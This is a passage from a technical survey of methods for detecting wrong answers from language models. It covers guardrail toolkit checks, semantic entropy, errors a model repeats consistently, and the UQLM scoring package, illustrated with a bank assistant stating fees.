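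The check is harder to turn on than most. The developer must add it to the configuration, supply the comparison question, and set a variable before each answer that needs checking. In NVIDIA's example, the check runs only on questions about people, where the generator is more likely to make things up. The developer therefore has to predict which questions the generator will get wrong, and errors on other questions reach the user unchecked.

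The second uncertainty check comes from Cleanlab, a company that sells a "trustworthiness" score for language-model answers. NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration* gives the default threshold as 0.6. The toolkit includes the connection to Cleanlab's service, but the check is still an add-on because the developer needs an account and a key for that service. NVIDIA's pages name the software package for the connection as `cleanlab-tlm` in one place and `cleanlab-studio` in another.

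Cleanlab's score covers more than the chance of error. A high score indicates that an answer is probably correct in question answering, but that it is helpful and informative in open-ended chat. A low score can also mean that the generator was right this time but might be wrong if asked again. A developer who wants to block false statements about fees should test the score on questions about fees, because the score reflects a different standard in general conversation.

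### Truth checks that don't measure uncertainty

Several other checks compare the answer with a text that the developer or user supplies, though their names suggest that they test for truth.

LLM Guard's "FactualConsistency" is the most misleading of these names. Protect AI's *Factual Consistency Scanner* describes a language-inference model that decides whether the answer contradicts the prompt. If the prompt is only "What is the transaction charge?", a wrong answer of 23.99% doesn't contradict it, so the check can catch the error only if the application has put the fee schedule into the prompt. Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* is clearer that the developer has to supply the source text for its equivalent check, or a function that fetches it.

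NVIDIA's "self check facts" also compares an answer with retrieved passages. It returns a number between 0 and 1, but the language model behind it answers only yes or no. NVIDIA uses a number to match the format of other checks that do produce graded scores. A 0 can mean that the answer is unsupported, but the toolkit also records 0 and blocks the answer if the checking model reaches its token limit (1,024 by default) before giving a verdict. This can happen with models that write out long reasoning first. A developer could mistake these zeros for evidence that the generator hallucinated, when the actual problem is the limit setting.

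The share of toolkits that appear to offer uncertainty scores depends on what a survey counts. In 2024, Dong and colleagues credited three of six toolkits with covering uncertainty, though they compared a different set of products. The table here counts only scores for the generator's own answer that are computed without a reference, and one toolkit in eight provides one. Including IBM's detector library would not have raised the count, because its uncertainty methods apply only to the detectors.

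### Why uncertainty scores are rarer

NVIDIA documents one obstacle in the design of NeMo Guardrails, which has two engines for running checks. One, IORails, gives each check only the user's message and the generator's answer. That is enough for a toxicity detector or a jailbreak classifier, but the sampling check needs the full prompt that the generator received, and some groundedness checks need the retrieved passages. IORails can't run seven of the 36 answer checks, and each of those seven needs one of these missing inputs. Cleanlab's check works on both engines.

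This usually causes the developer no trouble, because the toolkit switches to its other engine, LLMRails, and logs the reason. But only IORails can run NVIDIA's checks on individual tool calls. If a developer requests both those checks and the sampling check in one configuration, the toolkit stops with an error. Someone building an agent that moves money between accounts therefore can't use one configuration to check each transfer and test whether the agent's answers are consistent, unless they use an outside service such as Cleanlab's.

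Added delay and computing are a plausible reason for leaving uncertainty checks out of a product, with some documentary support. With the default settings, one checked answer takes four calls to a language model instead of one: the original answer, two more samples and the comparison. The two samples can run at the same time, which limits the delay but not the amount of computing. In NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, a small groundedness model takes about 45 milliseconds when loaded in memory and about 220 as a separate service, and NVIDIA calls it much faster than asking a language model to check the answer. Repeated sampling should be slower still. But NVIDIA doesn't give delay or computing as a reason for the omission, and its own jailbreak rules take about two seconds on average on an ordinary processor in the recommended set-up, compared with 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

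Lack of access to token probabilities is at most a partial explanation for why a toolkit would omit an uncertainty score. The sampling check needs only text, so toolkit makers could have included a score without the probabilities. None of them documents lack of access as a reason.

Missing labels are another plausible reason toolkits leave out uncertainty detectors, though this too is undocumented. A developer needs examples of right and wrong answers to find out whether a score of 0.6 is a sensible threshold, even if the score itself can be produced without labelled data or model training, as a tutorial published by LlamaIndex, which makes software for retrieval-based applications, says of Cleanlab's scores. A company that makes a toxicity detector can label one large collection of insults and use it for every customer, but whether an answer about fees is correct depends on the bank, the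 date and the generator, so the customer has to do much of the labelling.

There is clearer evidence that no threshold has become standard. NVIDIA uses 0.6 as the default for Cleanlab's score and 0.7 in its example of how to change it. Cleanlab's instructions for setting up checks on scores from 0 to 1 list 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as typical values. An answer that scores 0.65 would pass at 0.5 or 0.6 and fail at 0.7 or 0.9. But the lack of a standard threshold can't be the main explanation for the gap, because NVIDIA had no agreed threshold for jailbreaks either and still shipped a rule whose default misses more than two-thirds of them.

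A more likely explanation, though no toolkit maker gives it, is that jailbreak filters are easier to sell as a standard part. A filter needs only the message, so a company can train one classifier and offer it to every customer, whatever generator they use. That would help explain why *Guardrails*, a catalogue of detectors from Mozilla.ai, lists at least five products or model families for prompt injection and jailbreaks. An uncertainty score, however, has to reflect how a particular generator behaves on a particular question, and computing it often requires running that generator again. Developers who want one may do better with a dedicated package, such as UQLM, than with a general safeguard toolkit.

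## Semantic entropy: detecting unreliable answers by asking again

The sampling check in NeMo Guardrails sends the generator the same question again and returns a yes or no. Semantic entropy also starts from several answers to one question, but turns them into a number that rises as the answers spread over more meanings. The score is good at detecting errors that vary between samples, but it misses errors that the generator repeats every time. On some question sets, most errors are repeated ones.

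### Why the spread of wordings misleads

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. The obvious way to apply it to a language model is to treat every distinct string of words as a separate outcome.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the question "What is the capital of France?" to show how entropy can overstate a model's uncertainty when two answers mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome", even though the model has put 0.9 of its probability on Paris. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

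The problem is worse for a chatbot that answers in sentences, because a sentence has many more paraphrases than a single word. A score based on strings would flag a bank assistant's answer as uncertain just because "the charge is 3%" can be phrased in a dozen ways.

### The calculation, step by step

The best-known version of the method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*. It has four steps:

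1. **Sample.** The generator answers the question ten times at temperature 1, a setting that leaves a good deal of randomness in its choice of words. It also answers once at 0.1, where it nearly always picks the most probable words. The researchers grade this last answer as right or wrong.
2. **Group.** A language model checks whether two answers entail each other. If each follows from the other, given the question, they go in the same group. The program compares a new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
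3. **Estimate each group's probability.** The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group, then scales the totals so that they sum to 1. If the provider hides token probabilities, it uses each group's share of the ten answers instead. This "discrete" version performed about as well.
4. **Compute the entropy**, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all the groups.

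Suppose the bank's assistant has no fee schedule and answers the question about the transaction charge from memory. Seven of its ten answers give 3%, two give 2.5% and one gives 23.99%. With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples. Ten answers that all mean 3% score 0, and so do ten that all mean 23.99%, even though that charge is false.

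The score of 0.80 also applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it is the same whichever of the three figures the customer receives. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a query from scores for a query and a particular answer. The formula above gives the first type.

Grouping the answers by meaning takes the most judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The entailment check put these in different groups, so the model looked uncertain about a fact it had right. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found their entailment check was right about 93% of the time on one question set and 96% on another. A bank would have to decide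 whether "about 3%" and "3%" mean the same thing.

### From the first test to the *Nature* experiment

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and no chat training. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied paragraph. Just counting the distinct meanings among the ten samples gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on trivia a developer gets most of the benefit from grouping answers by meaning alone. The largest model's answers had 3.9 distinct meanings on average for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

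*SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which NVIDIA adapted for its own check, appeared a month later and applied repeated sampling to longer text. Its test set was 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, and it scored each sentence. The best variant uses a language model to make the comparisons, which the paper describes as computationally heavy.

In the broader *Nature* experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school-level maths problems. GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers, and the researchers checked its grading against human judgements. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

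| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings in ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The generator's own verdict on its answer, after examples with known verdicts | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of token sequences in ten answers | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the generator's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy kept a steady lead, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It also needs no labelled answers, whereas the trained classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

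The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. The results therefore apply to an assistant that answers from memory, and less to the bank's assistant when it can consult its fee schedule.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it declines to answer the questions with the highest entropy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and withholds the 20 most uncertain answers, of which 16 are wrong. It is then right on 56 of the remaining 80, or 70%, but the customer gets no answer to 20 questions, including four the model would have got right. They combined this accuracy over all possible cut-offs into one measure, and semantic entropy beat the other methods on that too.

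The paper claims only to detect confabulations, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though only the random seed had changed. A user who gets just one of these answers can't tell whether it is right, since the model may state it with full confidence. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) links overconfident hallucinations to this mismatch between semantic entropy and the confidence a model expresses in words.

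### Newer models and reasoning models

The chat models in the *Nature* experiment are several generations old, and results on later models are less consistent. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested six scores based on agreement between samples, including a version of semantic entropy, on three models and four question sets. On TriviaQA, the best of the six reached 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so semantic entropy did no better than that. On PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, the best score was lower for Llama-3-8B (0.67) than for the two stronger models (0.77 and 0.79).

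A plausible reading is that strong models know most trivia, and that many of their remaining errors are false facts they learned and repeat. They still guess on obscure subjects, and their guesses vary. If so, a vendor's AUROC on trivia is a poor guide to how well the same score will work on questions about a bank's fees.

All six scores were close to useless on questions that have no answer. The best reached 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and 0.50 for the other two models. According to Chauhan, the models invented answers to these questions and then repeated them. He recommends a separate step that refuses such questions before any uncertainty score runs. That step should catch a customer's question about what the transaction charge will be in 2031.

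Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and two sound chains can differ in almost every sentence, so it is natural to group only the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to choose examples for further training, keeping those where the sampled chains agree on the answer. This is sensible, but if the chains repeat the same error, the wrong answer would enter the training data too.

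Sampling also takes more compute here, because every sample includes a full chain of reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that voting among chains usually requires 10 to 40 per question. It proposes tracking the model's uncertainty about the final answer at each step of a chain. Chains in which this uncertainty fell at every step were more often right, but the size of the overall fall predicted almost nothing about correctness. Keeping only the answers from chains with a fall at every step, about 74% of the total, raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and used roughly 1,500 tokens per question.

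That rule may not suit every model. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), uncertainty stayed high while the model explored, then dropped abruptly rather than declining steadily. Measuring uncertainty at the answer has better support. *Know What You Know* (2026) tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found that entropy in the answer predicted errors better than entropy in the reasoning text. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the largest reasoning models now on sale.

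### Long answers

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs about the same person can both be true without entailing each other. If one sample covers a scientist's family and another covers her career, a simple comparison would count the difference as uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the text into factual claims. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people with a Wikipedia page but little other coverage, and extracted 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions.

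This beat both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But once the researchers had withheld the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

The procedure also takes a lot of computing. Each claim needs two language model calls to write the questions and 18 to answer them. A one-paragraph biography has about seven claims, so checking it takes roughly 140 calls. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

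In late 2025, Kang and colleagues still described long answers as under-explored, although long answers matter more in practice than short ones. Chauhan proposes scoring each claim by how many samples contain it, but leaves testing to future work. One unsolved problem is matching a claim across samples that paraphrase or reorder the content.

### Reading the score from hidden states

Generating ten extra answers per question is too much for many applications. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the score from a single answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers calculated semantic entropy in the ordinary way for a set of training questions, labelled each question high or low, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. New questions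 then need no extra answers.

The probe predicted the high or low label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It worked nearly as well on the hidden state just before the model began to answer, so an application could decline a question without generating anything.

A further test suggests that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty rather than incidental features of the questions. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, though its training data included no questions with passages.

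On question sets it hadn't trained on, the probe detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by 8 to 11 AUROC points for short answers and 2 to 6 for sentence-length ones. But it performed worse than full sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds these probes into a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, cites a loss of about 10% in precision.

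A developer also needs access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models behind an API. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework in the same line as SelfCheckGPT, includes a module that saves computing in a different way. It counts how often each word or a close synonym appears in sampled answers and treats improbable words as a warning. This needs only text, but it goes back to measuring words rather than meaning, apart from matching synonyms.

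None of these ways to reduce computation helps detect an error that the model repeats. Such an error has low semantic entropy, so a probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to give it a low score.

### Errors that the model repeats

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, repeated sampling makes it look confident. In an example from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), a model called LLaDA was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball each time, but he plays football. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start and said that errors learned from bad training data need a different treatment. How much the limit matters depends on how common these errors are.

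*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent only if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The study tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

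Darshan and colleagues used a looser definition of a repeated error: two of three samples agreed and none contained the right answer. When they matched answers by shared words, repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the questions. When they required answers to entail each other, as semantic entropy does, the range fell to between 7% and 56%. For LLaDA on PopQA, the share fell from 65% to 20%. No single rate fits all these cases, but even with the stricter matching, repeated errors were too common to ignore in most of the combinations of model and questions they tested.

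Sampling temperature also affects the count. Simhi and colleagues, whose tests included semantic entropy, found fewer confident errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 1 than at 0.5, though some remained. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so they would probably have counted fewer self-consistent errors at the higher temperature used in the *Nature* experiment.

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This is partly a matter of definition, because the entropy is close to 0 when all the samples agree, so a wrong answer can hardly look more doubtful than a right one.

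To address this circularity, Darshan and colleagues sorted the errors with one measure of agreement and scored them with two others. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, with AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower. The gap was smaller than with the circular measure, and most scores on repeated errors were better than chance.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026) make the general objection in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". They also found over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test, when they examined how results vary with the prompt. A model that gives the same answer to ten identical prompts may therefore change it when the user phrases the question differently. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the question, which would expose some of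 the errors that resampling misses, but not a misconception that the model repeats however the question is phrased.

The disagreement matters most in medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a safety gate that can readily be used in clinical workflows. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Self-consistency here means applying a concept the same way across related prompts, not repeating an answer, so the finding doesn't test semantic entropy directly. It is still a reason not to replace a clinician's review with a low entropy score.

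### Checking repeated errors from outside

The first defence of the method is that varying errors are the bigger problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could, in principle, detect any type of error, and infer that confabulations are a principal category of error. That inference was fair for the models of 2023, but it is weaker for newer ones if varying errors keep becoming rarer as models get larger, as they did in the Qwen and Llama families.

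A more useful response is to add a second model, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on both models' hidden states. On question sets not used to train the probes, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

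If the second model is strong enough, a probe on it alone performs almost as well as the combination. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, while the combination reached 0.879. A developer whose generator sits behind an API could therefore run the probe on an open model and lose little performance. The probe takes one pass through that model instead of ten new answers, but unlike semantic entropy, it needs training answers labelled right or wrong.

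Asking a second model to judge the answer is simpler but less dependable. Chauhan argues that only a judge with independent training can catch an error that the generator repeats with high confidence. In his tests, GPT-4o was a good judge of Llama-3-8B's trivia answers (0.84), but the best judge of GPT-4o's answers reached only 0.65, no better than the sampling scores. A judge can't correct an answer if it doesn't know the relevant facts, and few models know more than a strong generator.

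For the bank, checking answers against the fee schedule is more reliable than checking them with any second model, because a groundedness check that has the right page can block an answer that states the wrong fee, no matter how often the assistant repeats it.

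## UQLM: uncertainty scores packaged for applications

When no fee schedule or other source covers a question, the bank can't run a groundedness check and has to use an uncertainty score instead. UQLM is an open-source Python package that calculates about 20 such scores. Staff at CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health-insurance company, released it in 2025. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *UQLM* and argue that few easy-to-use packages offer a broad choice of scores. They count NeMo Guardrails among the packages with a narrow choice.

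An application gives UQLM a list of questions and a connection to the generator, and UQLM returns each answer with a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means an error is less likely, the reverse of semantic entropy. Developers usually have to write their own code to block a doubtful answer or send it to a person. UQLM has no toxicity detector or jailbreak filter, so it can't replace a general safeguard toolkit.

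### What each family of scores needs

Bouchard and colleagues sort the scores into four families: black-box, white-box, judge and ensemble. The table splits the white-box family into three because its scores differ in cost.

| Family | What it measures | Access to the generator | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Agreement among several answers to one question | Text only | One per extra answer (five in UQLM's examples) |
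| White-box, one answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| White-box, P(True) | Probability of "True" in the generator's verdict on its own answer | Token probabilities | One |
| White-box, several answers | Token probabilities, usually combined with agreement | Token probabilities | One per extra answer |
| Judge | Verdicts of one or more models | Text only | One per judge |
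| Ensemble | Weighted average of other scores | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |

By default, UQLM uses an ensemble of two agreement scores and the generator's assessment of its own answer. With five extra answers, this takes seven model calls per question instead of one. Some agreement scores also use a language-inference model to compare the original answer with each extra answer in both directions, which adds ten passes through a smaller model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), the research paper behind the package, advises against these scores where users need a fast reply.

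Scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer take much less computation, since the generator has already calculated those probabilities. But many providers don't release them, which is why Bouchard and Chauhan couldn't calculate any white-box scores for GPT-3.5. UQLM reaches models through LangChain, a library that gives different providers' models a common interface, and some of LangChain's connectors don't pass the probabilities on.

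### Two scores from token probabilities

The product of an answer's token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer. UQLM's length-normalised score corrects for this by taking the geometric mean. For an answer of T tokens,

length-normalised score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The other common score is the probability of the least probable token:

minimum score = min(p₁, p₂, …, p_T)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their geometric mean is 0.6 (the cube root of their product, 0.216) and their minimum is 0.3. A filter that blocks answers scoring below 0.5 would pass this answer if it used the geometric mean and block it if it used the minimum. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but they can't both be the chance that the answer is right, and there is no guarantee that either is.

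The geometric mean works badly when only one word in a long sentence has a low probability. Suppose the bank's assistant writes a 30-token answer about the transaction charge, giving 29 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the token that determines the fee 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.95, which looks safe, while the minimum is 0.3.

The minimum doesn't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. If the assistant is equally likely to begin with "The" or "Your", neither word can have a probability above 0.5, so the answer scores at most 0.5 even if the assistant would give the same fee every time.

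### Agreement on a scale from 0 to 1

UQLM also converts semantic entropy into a confidence score by dividing the entropy by its highest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. In the earlier example, seven of the bank assistant's ten answers gave a charge of 3%, two gave 2.5% and one gave 23.99%, so the entropy was 0.80 nats. The maximum for ten answers is 2.30 nats, so the score is 1 − 0.80/2.30, or 0.65.

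The exact-match score compares the answer the customer receives with the others, so unlike semantic entropy, it can differ between answers to the same question. If the customer receives one of the seven 3% answers, six of the other nine match it and the score is 0.67. If the customer receives 23.99%, none match and the score is 0. Exact match suits figures and multiple-choice letters, but it counts "3%" and "about 3%" as different answers. The more lenient non-contradiction score uses a language-inference model to estimate the probability that the customer's answer contradicts each of the others, then averages the probabilities that it doesn't.

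A newer score in the package, CoCoA, combines agreement between answers with token probabilities. In Kang and colleagues' version, uncertainty is one minus the answer's probability, multiplied by its average dissimilarity from the other answers. An answer with a probability of 0.216 and an average dissimilarity of 0.5 gets 0.784 × 0.5, or 0.39. If all the answers agree, the dissimilarity is 0 and so is the uncertainty, even if the tokens were improbable. CoCoA therefore can't detect an error that the generator repeats every time.

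With any agreement score, the developer also has to keep the sampling temperature fixed. Kang and colleagues point out that a lower temperature makes the answers more alike without making them more accurate. A threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore let more errors through at a lower one.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A developer can also ask the generator to state its confidence. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the model is given a question and an answer and responds with a number from 0 to 100. This requires one extra call and no access to probabilities. But the model generates the number like any other text, so "95" doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of such answers are right. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that adversarial inputs can distort a model's stated confidence (*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*).

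UQLM's judge scores work similarly, but the developer can use a different model as the judge. The judge reads the question and answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The developer chooses one of four scales: correct or incorrect; correct, uncertain (worth 0.5) or incorrect; five steps from 0 to 1; or any number from 0 to 1. If the generator judges its own answer on the last scale, the result is much the same as stated confidence.

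With several judges, the developer also has to decide how to combine their scores. If three judges give 1, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.83, the median is 1 and the minimum is 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 passes the answer under the average or the median and blocks it under the minimum. Judges can score an answer without looking anything up, so judges that share a false belief can all give a wrong answer full marks.

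### The developers' own experiments

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the package on 1,000 questions from each of six public datasets. Two contain maths problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), two are multiple choice (CSQA and AI2-ARC), and two require short factual answers (NQ-Open and PopQA). GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now several generations old, each answered every question once and then 15 more times for the agreement scores.

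The table gives the F1 results for Gemini. Correct answers count as positives, so a score has a higher F1 when it keeps more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

| Question set | Best agreement score | Best token-probability score | Best judge | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
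| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Some of these numbers are less impressive when compared with those of a filter that passes every answer. Gemini got 70% of the SVAMP questions right, so such a filter would have a precision of 0.70, a true-positive rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The best agreement score improved on that F1 by only 0.07, and the best judge did worse. On NQ-Open, where Gemini got 28% right, passing everything would give an F1 of 0.44, and the best score was 0.57.

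AUROC shows the gap between the families more clearly. On SVAMP, the score based on semantic entropy reached 0.88, while the better of the two judges reached 0.51, about the same as guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that agreement and token-probability scores generally beat judges, but concede that newer models may judge better.

The best token-probability score depended on the type of question. The minimum had the higher F1 on the factual and multiple-choice sets, and the geometric mean did on both sets of maths problems. A developer who had tested only on factual questions would have chosen the wrong score for maths.

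### Combining the scores

Instead of choosing one score, a developer can combine several in an ensemble. UQLM multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for non-contradiction, 0.3 for the minimum token probability and 0.2 for a judge, an answer that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 1 gets 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.20, or 0.74. To tune the weights, the developer supplies questions with known answers. UQLM has the generator answer the questions, grades the results and searches for the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Unless the developer supplies a grading function, the generator grades its own answers against the known ones, so any grading mistakes affect the weights.

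Bouchard and Chauhan claim in their abstract that the tuned ensemble "typically surpasses its individual components", but their F1 results for Gemini support a weaker claim. The ensemble clearly beat the best single score on one of six sets, tied on two and lost on three, though usually by little. This comparison favours the single scores, because the best one for each set was chosen with hindsight, while a developer has to choose before seeing the results.

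*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), by the package's developers, reports stronger evidence from four models and nine data sets, including long answers and computer code. A classifier trained on the individual scores beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, with gains from as few as 100 labelled answers. When the training questions came from a different data set in the same field, the classifier still did better in 23 of 28 settings. The 2025 paper had tried logistic regression, one kind of trained classifier, but dropped it because most single scores did better, so the benefit may depend on which classifier a developer trains.

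The same study found that ensembles of agreement scores did almost as well as ensembles of all the scores, while ensembles built only from the token probabilities of one answer gained little. A bank is therefore unlikely to get a much better score from an ensemble without paying for extra answers. If it can afford them, grading 100 of its own assistant's answers would take perhaps a day or two.

### No score wins on every task

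Other groups have built packages for comparing uncertainty scores. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) brought scattered methods into one framework, with a benchmark that researchers can extend. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) used the framework to compare those methods. LM-Polygraph builds on Hugging Face's software, and Bouchard and colleagues think it could be easier for non-specialists to use. Their own package, UQLM, competes with it, but they credit Vashurin's group with two of UQLM's scores, CoCoA and the plain product of token probabilities.

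Kang and colleagues ran the most useful independent comparison. They tested 16 methods on two models newer than those in UQLM's first experiments, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K, and a set of biographies, where each answer makes many claims. The table gives the AUROC for five of the methods.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Llama-3-8B: maths | Llama-3-8B: biographies | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | GPT-4o-mini: maths | GPT-4o-mini: biographies |
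|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Collaboration among several models | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.933 | 0.671 |

LARS is a small model that uses the question, the answer and the token probabilities to predict whether the answer is reliable. It performed best on trivia for both models and on maths for Llama, but some of the survey's researchers invented it. It also needs labelled answers for training, unlike semantic entropy, which outperformed it on biographies.

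The ranking of the methods changes with both the task and the generator. Stated confidence had the highest AUROC of all 16 methods on biographies but did badly on maths. Collaboration among several models had the highest AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers and one of the lowest on Llama's trivia answers. Semantic entropy was never the best in the table, but it always did clearly better than guessing, so it is a reasonable first choice for a developer with no labelled answers.

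These results also complicate Bouchard and Chauhan's finding that judges do worst. P(True), a form of self-judgment, beat semantic entropy by almost 0.10 on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers but did slightly worse on Llama's. Performance seems to depend heavily on which model is the judge.

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) combine 29 uncertainty methods in one package, *UncertaintyZoo*. They tested them on a single task, deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and measured how strongly each score correlated with correct predictions. On ChatGLM3, a generative model with 6 billion parameters, no correlation was stronger than about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most were below 0.2.

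For CodeBERT, an older model that Wu and colleagues had trained on this task, average probability had a far better correlation, −0.953, but an application may not be able to calculate it. They describe average probability as a measure of how well the predictions match the true labels, so calculating it may require the right answer, which an application doesn't have. The highest predicted probability, which needs no label, had a correlation of only −0.106.

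The ChatGLM3 figures are also odd, because average probability and average negative log-likelihood both correlate positively with correctness, though one should generally fall when the other rises. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for ranking the methods, but it suggests that a score that works for trivia can fail on a specialised task. Agnimo and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance on answers that had to stick to a supplied text.

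### From a score to a filter

To turn a score into a filter, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds every answer that scores below it. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The filter withholds the 200 answers with the lowest scores, and half of these are wrong. Of the 800 answers that remain, 100 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, but customers also miss 100 correct answers.

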